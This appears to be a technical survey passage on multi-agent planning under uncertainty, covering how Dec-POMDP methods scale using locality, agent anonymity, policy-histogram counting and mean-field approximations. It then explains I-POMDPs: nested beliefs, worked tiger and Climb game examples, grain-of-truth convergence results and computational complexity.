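The main part of the computation grows exponentially only with the number of agents in a group, which is two for the firefighters. The method planned for 1,000 firefighters over two or three steps, 750 over four, 300 over five and 100 over six. Running time grew linearly with the number of agents, and the method ran out of memory before it ran out of time. The largest teams that Oliehoek and colleagues found in earlier work had 15 agents for sensor networks, 20 for general factored problems, and 100 for a model in which agents affect one another only in specified situations.

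The limit falls so quickly as the horizon grows because the method still has to consider every history. In a second test problem, where neighbouring islands must avoid broadcasting at the same time, each agent has three possible observations and some groups contain three agents. After three observations, each agent has 27 possible histories, so a group of three has 19,683 combinations. *A Survey on Large-Population Systems and Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the results for 1,000 agents promising, with the same reservation about the horizon.

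It is also hard to say how good the plans for the most agents are. On problems with up to four agents, the method was optimal or close to it wherever an exact solver could finish. For hundreds of agents, it was compared only with acting at random. Oliehoek and colleagues expect these plans to be close to optimal because the sixth step adds almost no penalty, which means the fires are nearly always out by then, but a better plan might have put them out sooner.

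### Agents that can swap places

The tiger problem has no locality to use, because an agent that opens a door resets the game for everyone. But its agents are interchangeable. The team gets 9 when one agent opens the prize door and the other listens, regardless of which agent does which. This property is called anonymity, and it means that outcomes depend on how many agents take each action, not on which agents take it.

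A configuration is a list of these counts. With N agents and |A| actions there are

$$\binom{N+|A|-1}{|A|-1}$$

configurations. For 12 agents with two actions, this is 13, compared with 4,096 joint actions. The configuration in which eight agents take one action and four take the other stands for 495 joint actions by itself. If the tiger problem had ten interchangeable agents, it would have 66 configurations instead of 59,049 joint actions, and the transition table would shrink from 236,196 entries to 264.

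Karabulut and Braun allow several groups of interchangeable agents. The members of a group must have the same actions and observations. Swapping two members' actions must not change the transition probabilities or the reward, and swapping their observations must not change the observation probabilities.

The model can count actions and observations separately because its observation probabilities don't depend on actions. If an agent's own action affected what it saw, the model would have to count action-observation pairs to record which observations went with which actions.

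### Why counting actions and observations backfires

Braun and colleagues (2022) used anonymity by treating a group as one large agent whose actions are configurations and whose observations are counts. The size of the tables and the computation needed to evaluate a policy became polynomial in N, but the number of policies grew enormously.

The reason is that the number of policies depends exponentially on the number of nodes in a policy tree, which grows with the number of possible observations. For two agents in the tiger problem, the group has six configurations to choose from and three possible observations, since zero, one or two agents can hear the growl on the left. A tree for two steps has 1 + 3 = 4 nodes, so there are 6⁴ = 1,296 policies, compared with 729 ordinary joint policies. With ten agents and three steps, there are 66 configurations and 11 possible observations. The tree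 has 1 + 11 + 121 = 133 nodes, which gives about 10²⁴² policies, compared with 2.5 × 10³³ ordinary joint policies.

Separate agents also could not carry out many of these policies. One, for example, is to listen, then open the right-hand door together if both agents heard a growl on the left, and listen again if they heard different things. Only a central controller could follow this rule. Karabulut and Braun discuss only the size of the explosion, but part of it comes from giving the group information that no member has.

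### Counting policies instead

Karabulut and Braun keep the counts in the tables but go back to ordinary policies, which map each agent's own observations to its actions. They count how many agents follow each policy. Any two agents in a group can swap policies without changing the team's expected reward, so the planner has to evaluate only one assignment for each list of counts, or histogram.

In their example, 12 agents have two actions and two observations each. A policy for two steps has three nodes, so there are 2³ = 8 policies. The agents can be assigned to them in

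$$8^{12} \approx 6.9 \times 10^{10}$$

ways, but the number of histograms is only

$$\binom{12+8-1}{8-1} = \binom{19}{7} = 50{,}388$$

The histogram with all 12 agents following the first policy replaces only one assignment of policies to agents, while the histogram with 11 following the first and one following the second replaces 12. On average, a histogram replaces about 1.4 million assignments.

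The best joint policy is always among these, even if it requires identical agents to behave differently. If one of two identical agents should make a repair while the other does nothing, the histogram records one agent for each policy. A planner that gave every agent the same deterministic policy would miss this solution.

Counting also reduces the computation needed to evaluate each histogram. Suppose six of the 12 agents follow one policy and six follow another. After one observation each, between zero and six agents in each half have made the first of the two possible observations, so there are 7 × 7 = 49 cases instead of 2¹² = 4,096. The planner weights each case by the number of joint observations it stands for. After two observations, the six agents in each half can be spread over four histories in 84 ways, giving 84 × 84 = 7,056 cases instead of 16.8 million.

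Karabulut and Braun also adapt dynamic programming, the method that builds policy trees from the last step and prunes them. The planner builds one set of trees per group instead of one per agent. Each tree's value vector has one entry for each pair of a state and a histogram of the other agents' trees. They prove that counting does not change the result, and that the running time is polynomial in N if the horizon and the numbers of groups, actions, and observations stay fixed.

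The fixed number of groups matters because agents in different groups aren't interchangeable. Splitting the 12 agents into two groups of six would give 1,716² histograms, or about 2.9 million, and making every agent different would bring the count back to 8¹² again.

### How large the polynomial is

The number of histograms for a group with p policies is a polynomial in N of degree p − 1. For the 12 agents in the example, the degree is 7. For the tiger problem, it is 26 with two steps and 2,186 with three. The table shows the practical effect.

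| Policies per agent | Agents | Assignments | Histograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ | 50,388 |
| 8 | 100 | 2.0 × 10⁹⁰ | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 27 (tiger, two steps) | 2 | 729 | 378 |
| 27 (tiger, two steps) | 10 | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 254 million |
| 2,187 (tiger, three steps) | 2 | 4.8 million | 2.4 million |
| 2,187 (tiger, three steps) | 10 | 2.5 × 10³³ | 7.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 2,187 (tiger, three steps) | 1,000 | about 10³³⁴⁰ | about 10⁸⁵⁹ |

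Counting how many agents follow each policy turns a hopeless problem for 100 agents into a merely large one when there are eight policies, but it makes no practical difference when there are 2,187. A histogram can replace at most N! assignments, one for each ordering of the agents, and it replaces that many only if every agent follows a different policy. For ten agents this is a factor of 3.6 million, which is little help against 10³³ assignments. The number of histograms grows polynomially in N rather than exponentially, but the polynomial has degree 2,186. Once the team is much larger than the number of policies, doubling it multiplies the number of histograms by almost 2²¹⁸⁶, or about 10⁶⁵⁸.

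The result therefore depends on having a short horizon and few policies. Pruning could keep p small, but this isn't guaranteed. If each agent had 300 trees, the number that survived pruning in the broadcast channel problem, counting would cut each value vector for five interchangeable agents from 32 billion entries to 1.4 billion.

Karabulut and Braun say the method is worth using only when N is large, but they give two thresholds. The first is more agents than policies, which means more than 2,187 agents for three steps of the tiger problem. The second is at least ten times as many agents as actions and observations, or about 30 agents. That seems far too low, since 30 agents would still have about 10⁶⁸ histograms.

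They report no experiments or running times. Their only worked example on a standard test problem is the tiger problem with two agents and two steps, which they use to show that counting isn't worthwhile for such a small team. For future work, they suggest more compact policies and coarser histograms, because a planner rarely needs exact counts.

### Very large teams as a continuous crowd

A mean-field approximation coarsens the problem further by replacing the counts with fractions. If 412 of 1,000 agents use a road, the planner records only that 41% of the team does. It then plans for one typical agent moving through a crowd described by these fractions, so the size of the problem no longer depends on N. If agents should take different roles, the typical agent can choose its role at random with the right probabilities.

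The approximation relies on three assumptions:

- The agents are interchangeable, or fall into a few large groups of interchangeable agents.
- Each agent's random outcomes are independent of the others', apart from shared influences that the model includes explicitly.
- A small change in the fractions has only a small effect on rewards and transitions.

Under these assumptions, individual differences average out. If each agent independently takes an action with probability q, the fraction that takes it has a standard deviation of

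$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{N}}$$

For q = 0.5, this is 0.05 with 100 agents and 0.005 with 10,000. Shared influences don't average out in this way. In a large tiger team where every agent listens, about 85% of the agents hear the growl on the left if the tiger is there, and about 15% do if it isn't. The planner still has to treat the tiger's position as uncertain, however many agents there are. Because each agent has to act on the growls it has heard, the planner also has to track the fraction of agents with each history, which remains difficult over long horizons.

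How quickly the error shrinks as agents are added depends on the reward. Suppose the team's loss is x² when a fraction x of the agents uses a road, and each agent uses it with probability 0.5. The mean-field loss is 0.25, while the true expected loss is 0.25 + 0.25/N, or 0.275 for ten agents and 0.2525 for 100. The error is proportional to 1/N because x² is smooth. If the loss is instead |x − 0.5|, which has a sharp corner at 0.5, the mean-field loss is zero. The true expected loss is about 0.4/√N, so reducing the error by a factor of ten takes 100 times as many agents. Errors can also build up over several steps, because a small error in the fractions at one step affects the next.

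The mean-field approximation fails if a single agent can determine the outcome. The tiger problem is an example, even though its agents are interchangeable. Suppose each of 1,000 agents opens a door with probability 0.001 and otherwise listens. On average 99.9% of the team is listening, so in a mean-field model with smooth effects, the growls would be almost fully reliable. But a single open door moves the tiger and makes every growl random, and the chance that at least one agent opens a door is 63%. Adding agents doesn't help, because one agent opening a door has the same effect in a team of a million.

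If one agent is known in advance to be decisive, for example because only it can relay messages, the planner can model that agent separately and use fractions for the rest. This doesn't work in the tiger problem, where any agent could be decisive. Policy counting still works there because it distinguishes configurations with one open door from those with none.

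## What an I-POMDP models

An I-POMDP models the problem of one agent that has its own interests and can decide only for itself, whereas the planner in a Dec-POMDP decides how every agent will act. The agent in an I-POMDP has to predict what the others will do and choose its best response, but it may not know what they want, what they have seen or how they choose their actions.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi define the framework for an agent i that interacts with one other agent, j. The definition is the same for N agents, except that i models N − 1 others.

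### Frames, types and models

A frame contains everything about an agent's planning problem except the belief: the agent's actions, observations, transition and observation probabilities, reward and optimality criterion. The criterion specifies how the agent adds up rewards over time, for example over three steps or with a discount. A type is a frame together with a belief. In the tiger problem, j's frame includes how well it hears and its rewards for opening each door, and its belief is the probability it assigns to the tiger being on the left.

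If j is rational, i can predict j's action from its type alone by solving j's planning problem for the best action. If several actions tie, i gives them equal probabilities. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call a type used this way an intentional model.

A subintentional model predicts j's actions without assuming that j has beliefs or goals. The simplest one gives every action the same probability. Another is fictitious play, in which i assumes that j draws its actions from a fixed but unknown distribution and estimates that distribution over time. A finite-state controller is a more powerful example.

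An interactive state (s, m_j) combines a physical state s with a model m_j of the other agent. An I-POMDP for agent i then has these parts:

- a set of interactive states, with i's initial belief over them;
- the joint actions a = (a_i, a_j);
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a);
- i's observations, with probabilities P(o_i | s′, a);
- i's own reward R_i, which usually depends only on the physical state and the joint action, but can also depend on j's model.

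The framework assumes that no agent can directly change or observe another's model. Agent i can influence j's belief indirectly by changing the world, which j may notice. Agent i has to infer what j believes and wants from the effects of j's actions.

### Updating a belief about another agent

When i acts and receives an observation, it has to update its belief about the world and its belief about j together. If j's model is intentional, the new probability of state s′ together with belief b_j′ for agent j is

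$$b_i'(s',b_j') \;\propto\; \sum_{s,\,b_j} b_i(s,b_j)\sum_{a_j} P(a_j \mid b_j)\,P(s' \mid s,a)\,P(o_i \mid s',a)\sum_{o_j} P(o_j \mid s',a)\,\mathbf{1}\big[b_j' = b_j^{a_j,o_j}\big]$$

where b_j^{a_j,o_j} is the belief j would have after taking action a_j and observing o_j, and the last factor is 1 if this equals b_j′ and 0 otherwise. For each state and belief of j that i considered possible, the update works as follows:

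1. Solve j's planning problem to predict its action, which gives P(a_j | b_j).
2. Predict the next state from both agents' actions.
3. Give more weight to the combinations that make i's own observation likely.
4. Predict what j might have observed, and work out how j would revise its belief in each case.

The formula leaves out j's frame because the frame never changes. If i is unsure of the frame, i repeats the calculation for each possible frame. For a subintentional model, i adds an observation j may have made to j's history instead of updating a belief.

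This is close to the update that Nair and colleagues use for best responses in a Dec-POMDP, where an agent tracks the state and its teammate's history and can look up the teammate's action in a known policy. In an I-POMDP, i has to work out j's action by solving j's problem, so every belief update also requires planning.

### Building up the levels

If j's belief is partly about i, then i's belief about j includes a belief about j's belief about i, and so on without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cut this off by building beliefs from the bottom up. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical state, so its type is an ordinary POMDP in which the other agent's actions are noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the physical state and about level-0 models of the other agent. A level-2 agent also considers level-1 models, and so on. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive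 POMDPs* (2014) writes this compactly as

$$IS_{i,0} = S, \qquad IS_{i,l} = S \times M_{j,\,l-1}$$

where IS_{i,l} is the set of interactive states for agent i at level l, and M_{j,l−1} is the set of models of j that it considers.

The planner solves the levels in the same order. Solving j's level-0 POMDPs gives the probabilities of j's actions. With these probabilities, i's level-1 problem can be solved as a POMDP, and its solution provides predictions for level 2.

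An I-POMDP fixes the level in advance, which is a simplification. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, 2026) point out that people use different numbers of levels in different situations. They propose representing this ability as a programming language in which terms such as "knows" and "wants" can be nested to any depth.

### A tiger game with separate rewards

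Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's two-agent tiger game differs from the team version in three ways. Each agent is rewarded only for its own actions, with the single-agent rewards of 10, −100 and −1. A listening agent also hears a creak from the door the other agent opens, or silence if the other agent listens. This signal is correct with probability 0.9, and each of the two wrong signals has probability 0.05. Finally, if one agent opens a door while the other listens, the growl the listener hears is still 85% accurate, but it comes from the tiger's new position.

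So j can't affect i's reward directly. It matters to i only because opening a door moves the tiger and makes earlier growls useless.

Suppose i is at level 1, there are three steps, and neither agent knows where the tiger is. Agent i knows that j's belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.5. A level-0 agent with that belief listens, so i predicts with certainty that j will listen. Agent j's belief will then be 0.85 or 0.15, depending on what it hears. The table shows i's belief after this prediction, and again after i hears a growl on the left and no creak.

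| Tiger | j's belief that the tiger is on the left | After the prediction | After i's observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

Agent i now gives probability 0.85 to the tiger being on the left, and 0.745 to j thinking so too. With two steps remaining, j will listen again whichever growl it heard. If i hears a second growl on the left, it estimates what j has heard as in the team problem, and expects j to open the right-hand door at the last step with probability 0.70, listen with probability 0.255, and open the left-hand door with probability 0.04.

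In this example creaks tell i nothing. It is certain that j is listening, so it would treat any creak as a mistake.

### Comparing it with noise

In the noise-based POMDP, each door has a 0.1 chance of opening by itself. This probability comes from an I-POMDP agent i that considers every value of j's belief between 0 and 1 equally likely. With one step left, j opens the left-hand door if its belief is below 0.1 and the right-hand door if it is above 0.9, so i predicts each action with probability 0.1.

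With one step, the two approaches therefore have the same value. With two steps, the I-POMDP agent expects a higher value because it accounts for j being more cautious when it still has time to listen again. With three steps, it can also track what j is likely to have learned. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi report that after one growl on the left and no creak, i predicts that j will listen with probability 0.966, open the right-hand door with probability 0.025 and open the left-hand door with probability 0.009. In the noise-based POMDP, the probability of a door opening stays at 0.2.

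Creaks are useful when i doesn't know what j believes. Suppose i is 85% sure that the tiger is on the left, expects j to open each door with probability 0.1, and hears another growl on the left. Its belief rises to 0.97 if it hears no creak, but only to just under 0.90 if it hears one, because j has probably opened a door and the tiger may have moved. That is slightly too low to justify opening a door at the last step. The noise-based POMDP doesn't include creaks, so its belief is 0.95 either way.

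The I-POMDP agent can also use a creak to predict the next few steps. If j has just opened a door, it no longer knows where the tiger is and is unlikely to open another soon. The growl that i heard with the creak came from the tiger's new position, so if the next growl comes from the same side, i can open the other door, even if the growls contradict its initial belief. A POMDP could also include creaks as observations, but if it treated j's actions as fixed noise, it couldn't predict that j will now be cautious.

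Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's comparison shows higher values for the I-POMDP, but a higher value doesn't always mean a better policy. In the example where i knows that j's belief is 0.5, both approaches lead i to listen twice and open a door if the growls agree. The I-POMDP agent expects a total of 2.72 from this policy, the same as if it were alone. The noise-based agent expects about 1.03, because it allows for j opening doors that j will leave shut. Against the same j, the two agents would earn the same reward. A fairer test would run both policies against the same opponents and compare the rewards they earned.

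### What carries over from POMDPs

The belief over interactive states is a sufficient statistic, so i can forget its history and plan from its current belief. The best expected total reward with t steps left is

$$V_t(b_i) = \max_{a_i}\Big[\sum_{s,\,m_j} b_i(s,m_j)\sum_{a_j}P(a_j \mid m_j)\,R_i(s,a_i,a_j) + \sum_{o_i}P(o_i \mid b_i,a_i)\,V_{t-1}\big(b_i^{a_i,o_i}\big)\Big]$$

The only change from the POMDP recursion is that i averages its reward over j's predicted actions.

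Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prove two further properties for finite nesting. First, in problems that never end, repeating this calculation with the second term multiplied by a discount factor γ converges to a single solution, and each repetition multiplies the error by at most γ. If γ is 0.9 and all rewards are between -100 and 100, 110 repetitions starting from zero bring the error below 0.01. Second, the value function is again the maximum of a set of linear functions, one for each policy tree, so algorithms can drop trees that are never best.

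Planning is still harder than in a POMDP, because each linear function needs a value for every interactive state. Even the tiger game has infinitely many interactive states, since j's belief can be any number from 0 to 1.

### Best response instead of equilibrium

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi argue that a self-interested agent can't choose its actions from a Nash equilibrium alone, because a game may have several equilibria and an equilibrium doesn't specify what to do if the other agents don't follow it.

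Both problems arise in the Climb Game from the learning experiments. In one equilibrium both agents pick their first action and get 11, and in another both pick their second and get 7. But if agent 1 expects the first equilibrium and agent 2 expects the second, they get −30.

An I-POMDP agent instead assigns a probability to each action its partner might take. Let x be the probability that agent 2 picks its first action, and suppose it otherwise picks its second. Agent 1 should then pick its first action if x is above about 0.77 and its second if x is below about 0.03. In between, it should pick its third, which earns 0 or 6 and avoids the risk of −30. The third action is part of neither equilibrium, but it is the best choice when agent 1 is unsure what agent 2 will do.

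This approach makes the choice of prior the hard part, because i's best response is only as good as its beliefs about j. In the tiger game, suppose i is certain that j will listen, but j actually opens a door at every step. Agent i will dismiss each creak as a false observation and rely on growls that are out of date. Bayes' rule can't correct this, because it never raises a model's probability from zero.

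### Agents that are each other's equals

An agent can't model another agent that uses the same number of levels. Two level-2 agents each model the other as level 1 or lower, and both are wrong. Raising both to level 3 doesn't fix this, because each then models the other as level 2 or lower.

Infinite nesting would remove the mismatch, but in general no computer could finish the belief update. An unboundedly rational i would have to model j modelling i, including the decision that i is still trying to make. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this impossibility to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem. They therefore treat finite nesting as an approximation and accept that an agent may fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent.

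Seuken and Zilberstein doubted that this approximation could be relied on to come close to the optimum. They believed that for every level there is some problem on which the loss is arbitrarily large. The Climb Game supports them, at least if level-0 agents expect the other's three actions to be equally likely:

| Level | Agent 1 picks | Agent 2 picks | Reward if they meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Third | Third | 5 |
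| 1 | Third | Second | 6 |
| 2 and above | Second | Second | 7 |

Further reasoning never gets the agents to 11. Changing the game's 11 to 1,000 and each −30 to −1,000 leaves every choice in the table the same, and the agents still earn only 7. They could do better if each started out fairly sure that the other would pick its first action, but then the prior would already contain the solution.

Seuken and Zilberstein also point out that even a single level has infinitely many possible models. A planner that considers only some of them makes a second approximation, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi give no bound on the resulting loss.

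More sophisticated opponents may also deceive and exploit an agent that can't model them. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) tries to limit this by adding anomaly detection, so that the agent can notice behaviour that doesn't fit its models.

### Where the levels start

Every higher level is built on level 0, which researchers define in different ways. In *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013), a level-0 agent assumes that the other agent acts at random, an idea taken from the cognitive hierarchy model in game theory. *ℵ-IPOMDP* starts one level lower, with agents that react without planning ahead.

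The choice can change what a level-1 agent predicts. Suppose a level-0 agent in the tiger game is 93% sure where the tiger is, with two steps left. If it assumes that each door opens by itself with probability 0.1, it should listen again, for an expected total of 3.6 compared with 1.3 for opening a door. If it assumes that the other agent picks each of its three actions with equal probability, it should open a door now, because the tiger will probably move. Opening a door is still worth 1.3, but listening is worth −1.3. A level-1 agent would therefore predict listening under the first definition and opening a door under the second.

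### Learning what the others will do

Experience may correct a poor prior, as long as the prior doesn't rule out the truth. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees what everyone does, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to them. If the players' initial beliefs are compatible with the strategies they use, they learn to predict one another accurately, and their play comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium.

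In this account the players reach an equilibrium by learning, so nobody has to assume one from the start. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi took the result as a strong sign that I-POMDP agents could behave almost optimally, though they left open whether it applied to those agents.

Compatibility is the difficult condition to meet. It holds if each player gives some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the others' actual strategies. Strictly, each player's beliefs only have to give positive probability to anything that can really happen. This is still demanding in an endless game. Suppose i thinks j picks between two actions at random. Any particular sequence of 100 actions then has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and any endless sequence has probability zero. If j actually follows a fixed pattern, i's beliefs give that pattern probability zero, even though they give each single action positive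 probability. Sandroni (2000), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium*, later replaced the requirement with almost absolute continuity, which is both necessary and sufficient.

I-POMDP agents usually can't see one another's actions, so a different result applies to them. If their initial beliefs meet a similar condition, their behaviour converges, but only to a subjective equilibrium. There, each agent's beliefs fit what it observes, though they may be wrong about things it never observes. Finding natural priors that meet the condition has also proved difficult.

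*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma to show how fragile the condition is. Suppose each player thinks the other will cooperate until some unknown step, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best response to this belief is a strategy of the same kind, so both players' beliefs can be correct. But if they also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer among the strategies they consider. A Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the agents it models, so two such agents can't easily model each other.

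Leike and colleagues avoid this problem with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. A program could be written to ask the oracle which of two answers the program is more likely to give, and then give the other. The oracle avoids the contradiction by replying at random with equal chances, so the program gives each answer half the time and neither is more likely.

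Agents that share such an oracle can have consistent beliefs about one another without levels. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use it in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* to construct a set of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs over the set. They prove that Bayesian players with such beliefs satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions in known repeated games, which the 2016 paper had not fully shown.

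If the players don't know the game either, best responses may not be enough, because an agent that wrongly thinks an action is dangerous may never try it and so never learn that it is safe. Wyeth and colleagues prove convergence for agents that use Thompson sampling instead. Such an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true, which makes it explore.

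This answers the self-reference objection in principle, since equals can model each other consistently, but it doesn't give I-POMDP planners a practical method. A computer can approximate the oracle increasingly closely, but it can't calculate how close the approximation is. The problem of multiple equilibria also remains. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that two Thompson-sampling agents needn't learn to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium. The outcome depends on their priors and on chance.

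### How it differs from a Dec-POMDP

Doshi (2012), in *Decision Making in Complex Multiagent Contexts*, describes Dec-POMDPs and I-POMDPs as complementary. They differ mainly in whose problem the planner solves and what it must know beforehand.

| | Dec-POMDP | I-POMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Whose problem it is | The whole team's | One agent's |
| Whose reward counts | The team's shared reward | The agent's own |
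| Solution | A joint policy | A policy for one agent, based on its beliefs |
| Other agents' policies | The planner chooses them | The agent predicts them from its models |
| Required in advance | A model of the world | A model of the world and a prior over the other agents' models |
| Meaning of "optimal" | No joint policy earns the team more | No policy earns the agent more, if its prior and nesting level are right |

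A team can also use I-POMDPs, with each agent solving its own problem using the shared reward and modeling the others as cooperative. Seuken and Zilberstein argue that this is a poor substitute for solving the Dec-POMDP, because a fully adequate belief about a cooperative teammate would need infinite nesting. A Dec-POMDP planner avoids this nesting by choosing both policies together, so in the Climb Game it picks the entry worth 11. Seuken and Zilberstein add that this advantage is clearest on small problems, since the approximate methods used for larger Dec-POMDPs can also be arbitrarily far from the optimum.

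Policies from a Dec-POMDP planner can be relied on to work together only if every agent receives and follows its policy. If a robot has to work with a partner that another company programmed, nobody has chosen their policies jointly. The robot can still treat the situation as an I-POMDP if its prior includes a reasonably accurate model of the partner.

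## How an I-POMDP grows with agents, models and nesting depth

An agent in an I-POMDP searches only over its own policies, whereas a Dec-POMDP planner searches over combinations of every agent's policies. Adding agents to an I-POMDP still multiplies the number of probabilities the agent has to track, because each other agent could have any of several models and every combination of models needs its own probability.

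*Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (Sonu, Chen and Doshi, 2015) gives the example of police who must keep order at three protest sites. The protest at each site has low, medium or high intensity, which makes 3³ = 27 states. The police send each of two units to one of the sites, so they have nine actions. With eight possible observations, they have 9⁹, or about 387 million, policies for two steps, regardless of the number of protestors.

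### Interactive states and joint actions

Let N be the number of agents including the police, and suppose the police consider M models of each protestor. An interactive state combines one physical state with one model per protestor, so there are

$$|S|\,M^{N-1}$$

interactive states. The table gives this number for 27 states and ten models per protestor, along with the number of joint actions the protestors can take if each has four actions.

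| Other agents | Interactive states | Joint actions of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 4 |
| 2 | 2,700 | 16 |
| 5 | 2.7 million | 1,024 |
| 10 | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 1.0 million |
| 20 | 2.7 × 10²¹ | 1.1 × 10¹² |

The joint actions matter because the police don't see what the protestors do. To update their belief, they have to sum over every combination of models and, for each one, over all |A|^(N−1) joint actions the protestors might have taken. Sonu and colleagues put the cost of a complete update on the order of

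$$(N-1)\,M\,|S|^2\,|O|\,\big(M|A|\big)^{N-1}$$

so each extra protestor multiplies it by about M|A|, which is 40 in this example.

The most direct calculation requires all of this, but some of it is avoidable. If the police treat the protestors' models as independent of one another given the physical state, they can store a separate distribution for each protestor, which takes 5,427 numbers for twenty protestors instead of 2.7 × 10²¹. They can also average over each protestor's models to get the probability of each of its actions before combining the protestors. They must still sum over |A|^(N−1) joint actions.

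Treating the other agents' models as independent is also an approximation, because a single observation can make them correlated. Suppose the tiger game has two other agents, and each opens the left door with probability 0.1 and otherwise listens. Agent i hears a creak from the left with probability 0.9 if anyone opens that door and 0.05 if nobody does. After a creak, the probability that any given one of the others opened the door is 0.43, but the probability that both did is only 0.04, because one agent opening the door is enough to explain the creak. If i kept a separate distribution for each agent, it would calculate the probability that both did as 0.18.

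### The growth in practice

Sonu and colleagues timed a solver that doesn't use any structure in the policing problem. It builds a tree of the beliefs the police could reach and works backwards through it.

| Protestors | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 s | 19 s |
| 3 | 3 s | 38 s |
| 4 | 39 s | 223 s |
| 5 | 603 s | 2,480 s |

With two steps, adding a fourth protestor multiplies the planning time by 13, and adding a fifth multiplies it by another 15. Each protestor has four actions, so the growth in joint actions would explain only a factor of four. The rest presumably comes from their models. If each further protestor also multiplied the time by 15, a two-step plan for ten protestors would take more than ten years to compute. The three-step times rise more slowly at first, probably because work that doesn't depend on the number of protestors takes up most of the time in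 the smallest cases.

With five protestors instead of two, the solver takes 600 times as long, but the police's expected total reward over two steps falls by less than 1%, from 77.42 to 76.88.

### Nesting depth

If the protestors' models are intentional, the planner also has to solve each of them, and each may contain further models.

With two agents, an agent at level l considers M models of the other at level l − 1. Each of those models contains M models of the first agent at level l − 2, and so on down to level 0. The number of problems to solve is therefore M + M² + … + M^l, and the last term is by far the largest when M is large. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi give the count as O(M^l) POMDPs, meaning at most a constant times M^l.

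With N agents, every model above level 0 contains M models of each of N − 1 others, so (N − 1)M takes the place of M and the count becomes

$$O\big(((N-1)M)^l\big)$$

*Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (Zeng and Doshi, 2014) gives the same bound for a graphical form of I-POMDPs. The table shows the number of level-0 models for M = 10.

| Other agents | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
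|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 |
| 20 | 200 | 40,000 | 8 million |

This count grows exponentially with nesting depth, but for a fixed level it is only polynomial in the number of agents. Going from five other agents to twenty multiplies the level-2 count by 16, but the number of interactive states by 10¹⁵.

The bound understates how hard it is to plan for large teams, because it counts problems without regard to their size. In the policing example, a level-0 model is an ordinary POMDP with 27 states, but a level-1 agent that models five others faces 2.7 million interactive states. At level 2, the police would have to solve 2,500 level-0 problems and 50 level-1 problems before solving their own.

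In Zeng and Doshi's tests, one more level of nesting made planning much slower even with two agents. Their plain exact method took 6.7 seconds to plan four steps of a machine maintenance problem at level 1 and 5 minutes 12 seconds at level 2, which is 47 times as long.

Much of this work can be repetition. If every model at a given level draws on the same pool of lower-level models, with M for each of the N agents, the planner needs to solve each model only once. That makes at most lNM problems, so the number no longer grows exponentially with depth. For six agents, ten models and level 3, there are at most 180 problems instead of 127,550. If the agents are also interchangeable, one pool of ten models serves for all of them, and the maximum falls to 30.

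Not every method shares models. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* describes one that draws a fresh sample of models inside every model, so the total number of samples grows exponentially with the nesting level. Sharing models doesn't reduce the number of interactive states, because each agent could still have any model in the pool. Reducing that number takes a solver that counts agents instead of tracking each one, which requires anonymity.

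### Models multiply over time

The counts so far describe the first step. At every later step, agent i has to replace each model of j with one for every observation j might have received. If several actions tie for best, it also needs one for each of those. Zeng and Doshi bound the number of models of one agent after t steps by

$$M\,\big(|A||O|\big)^t$$

Without ties, the number of models grows by a factor of only |O| per step. Each protestor has eight possible observations, so ten models would become 80 after one step and 640 after two. With five protestors, the number of interactive states would rise from 2.7 million to 88 billion and then to 2.9 × 10¹⁵. In an I-POMDP, the curse of history comes from the other agents' observations as well as the agent's own.

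The solution times for the policing problem don't reflect this growth because Sonu and colleagues represented the protestors as finite-state controllers. An observation only moves a controller from one memory state to another, so the set of models stays the same size. A solver that tracked the protestors' beliefs could have been much slower.

On the other hand, the bound can be far too high. If j starts the tiger game with one of ten beliefs and listens four times, it could have heard 16 sequences of growls, which makes 160 models. But opposite growls cancel, so there are at most 50 different resulting beliefs.

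Many different beliefs also lead to the same behaviour. Zeng and Doshi prove that i can merge two models of j without changing i's best policy if both predict the same behaviour for all the remaining steps. At the last step of the tiger game, j can only listen or open one of two doors, so i never needs more than three models of j, ignoring ties. With two steps left, a j that plans as if it were alone needs only the five policy trees that Kaelbling and colleagues kept. As the game goes on, i has fewer behaviours to tell apart even though the number of possible beliefs rises. However, i generally has to solve the models to find out which are equivalent.

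### Is an I-POMDP only as hard as a POMDP?

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi conclude from their count that finite-horizon I-POMDPs are PSPACE-hard, like POMDPs, and usually PSPACE-complete. This would put them in a class that theorists believe is smaller than that of Dec-POMDPs, which are NEXP-complete.

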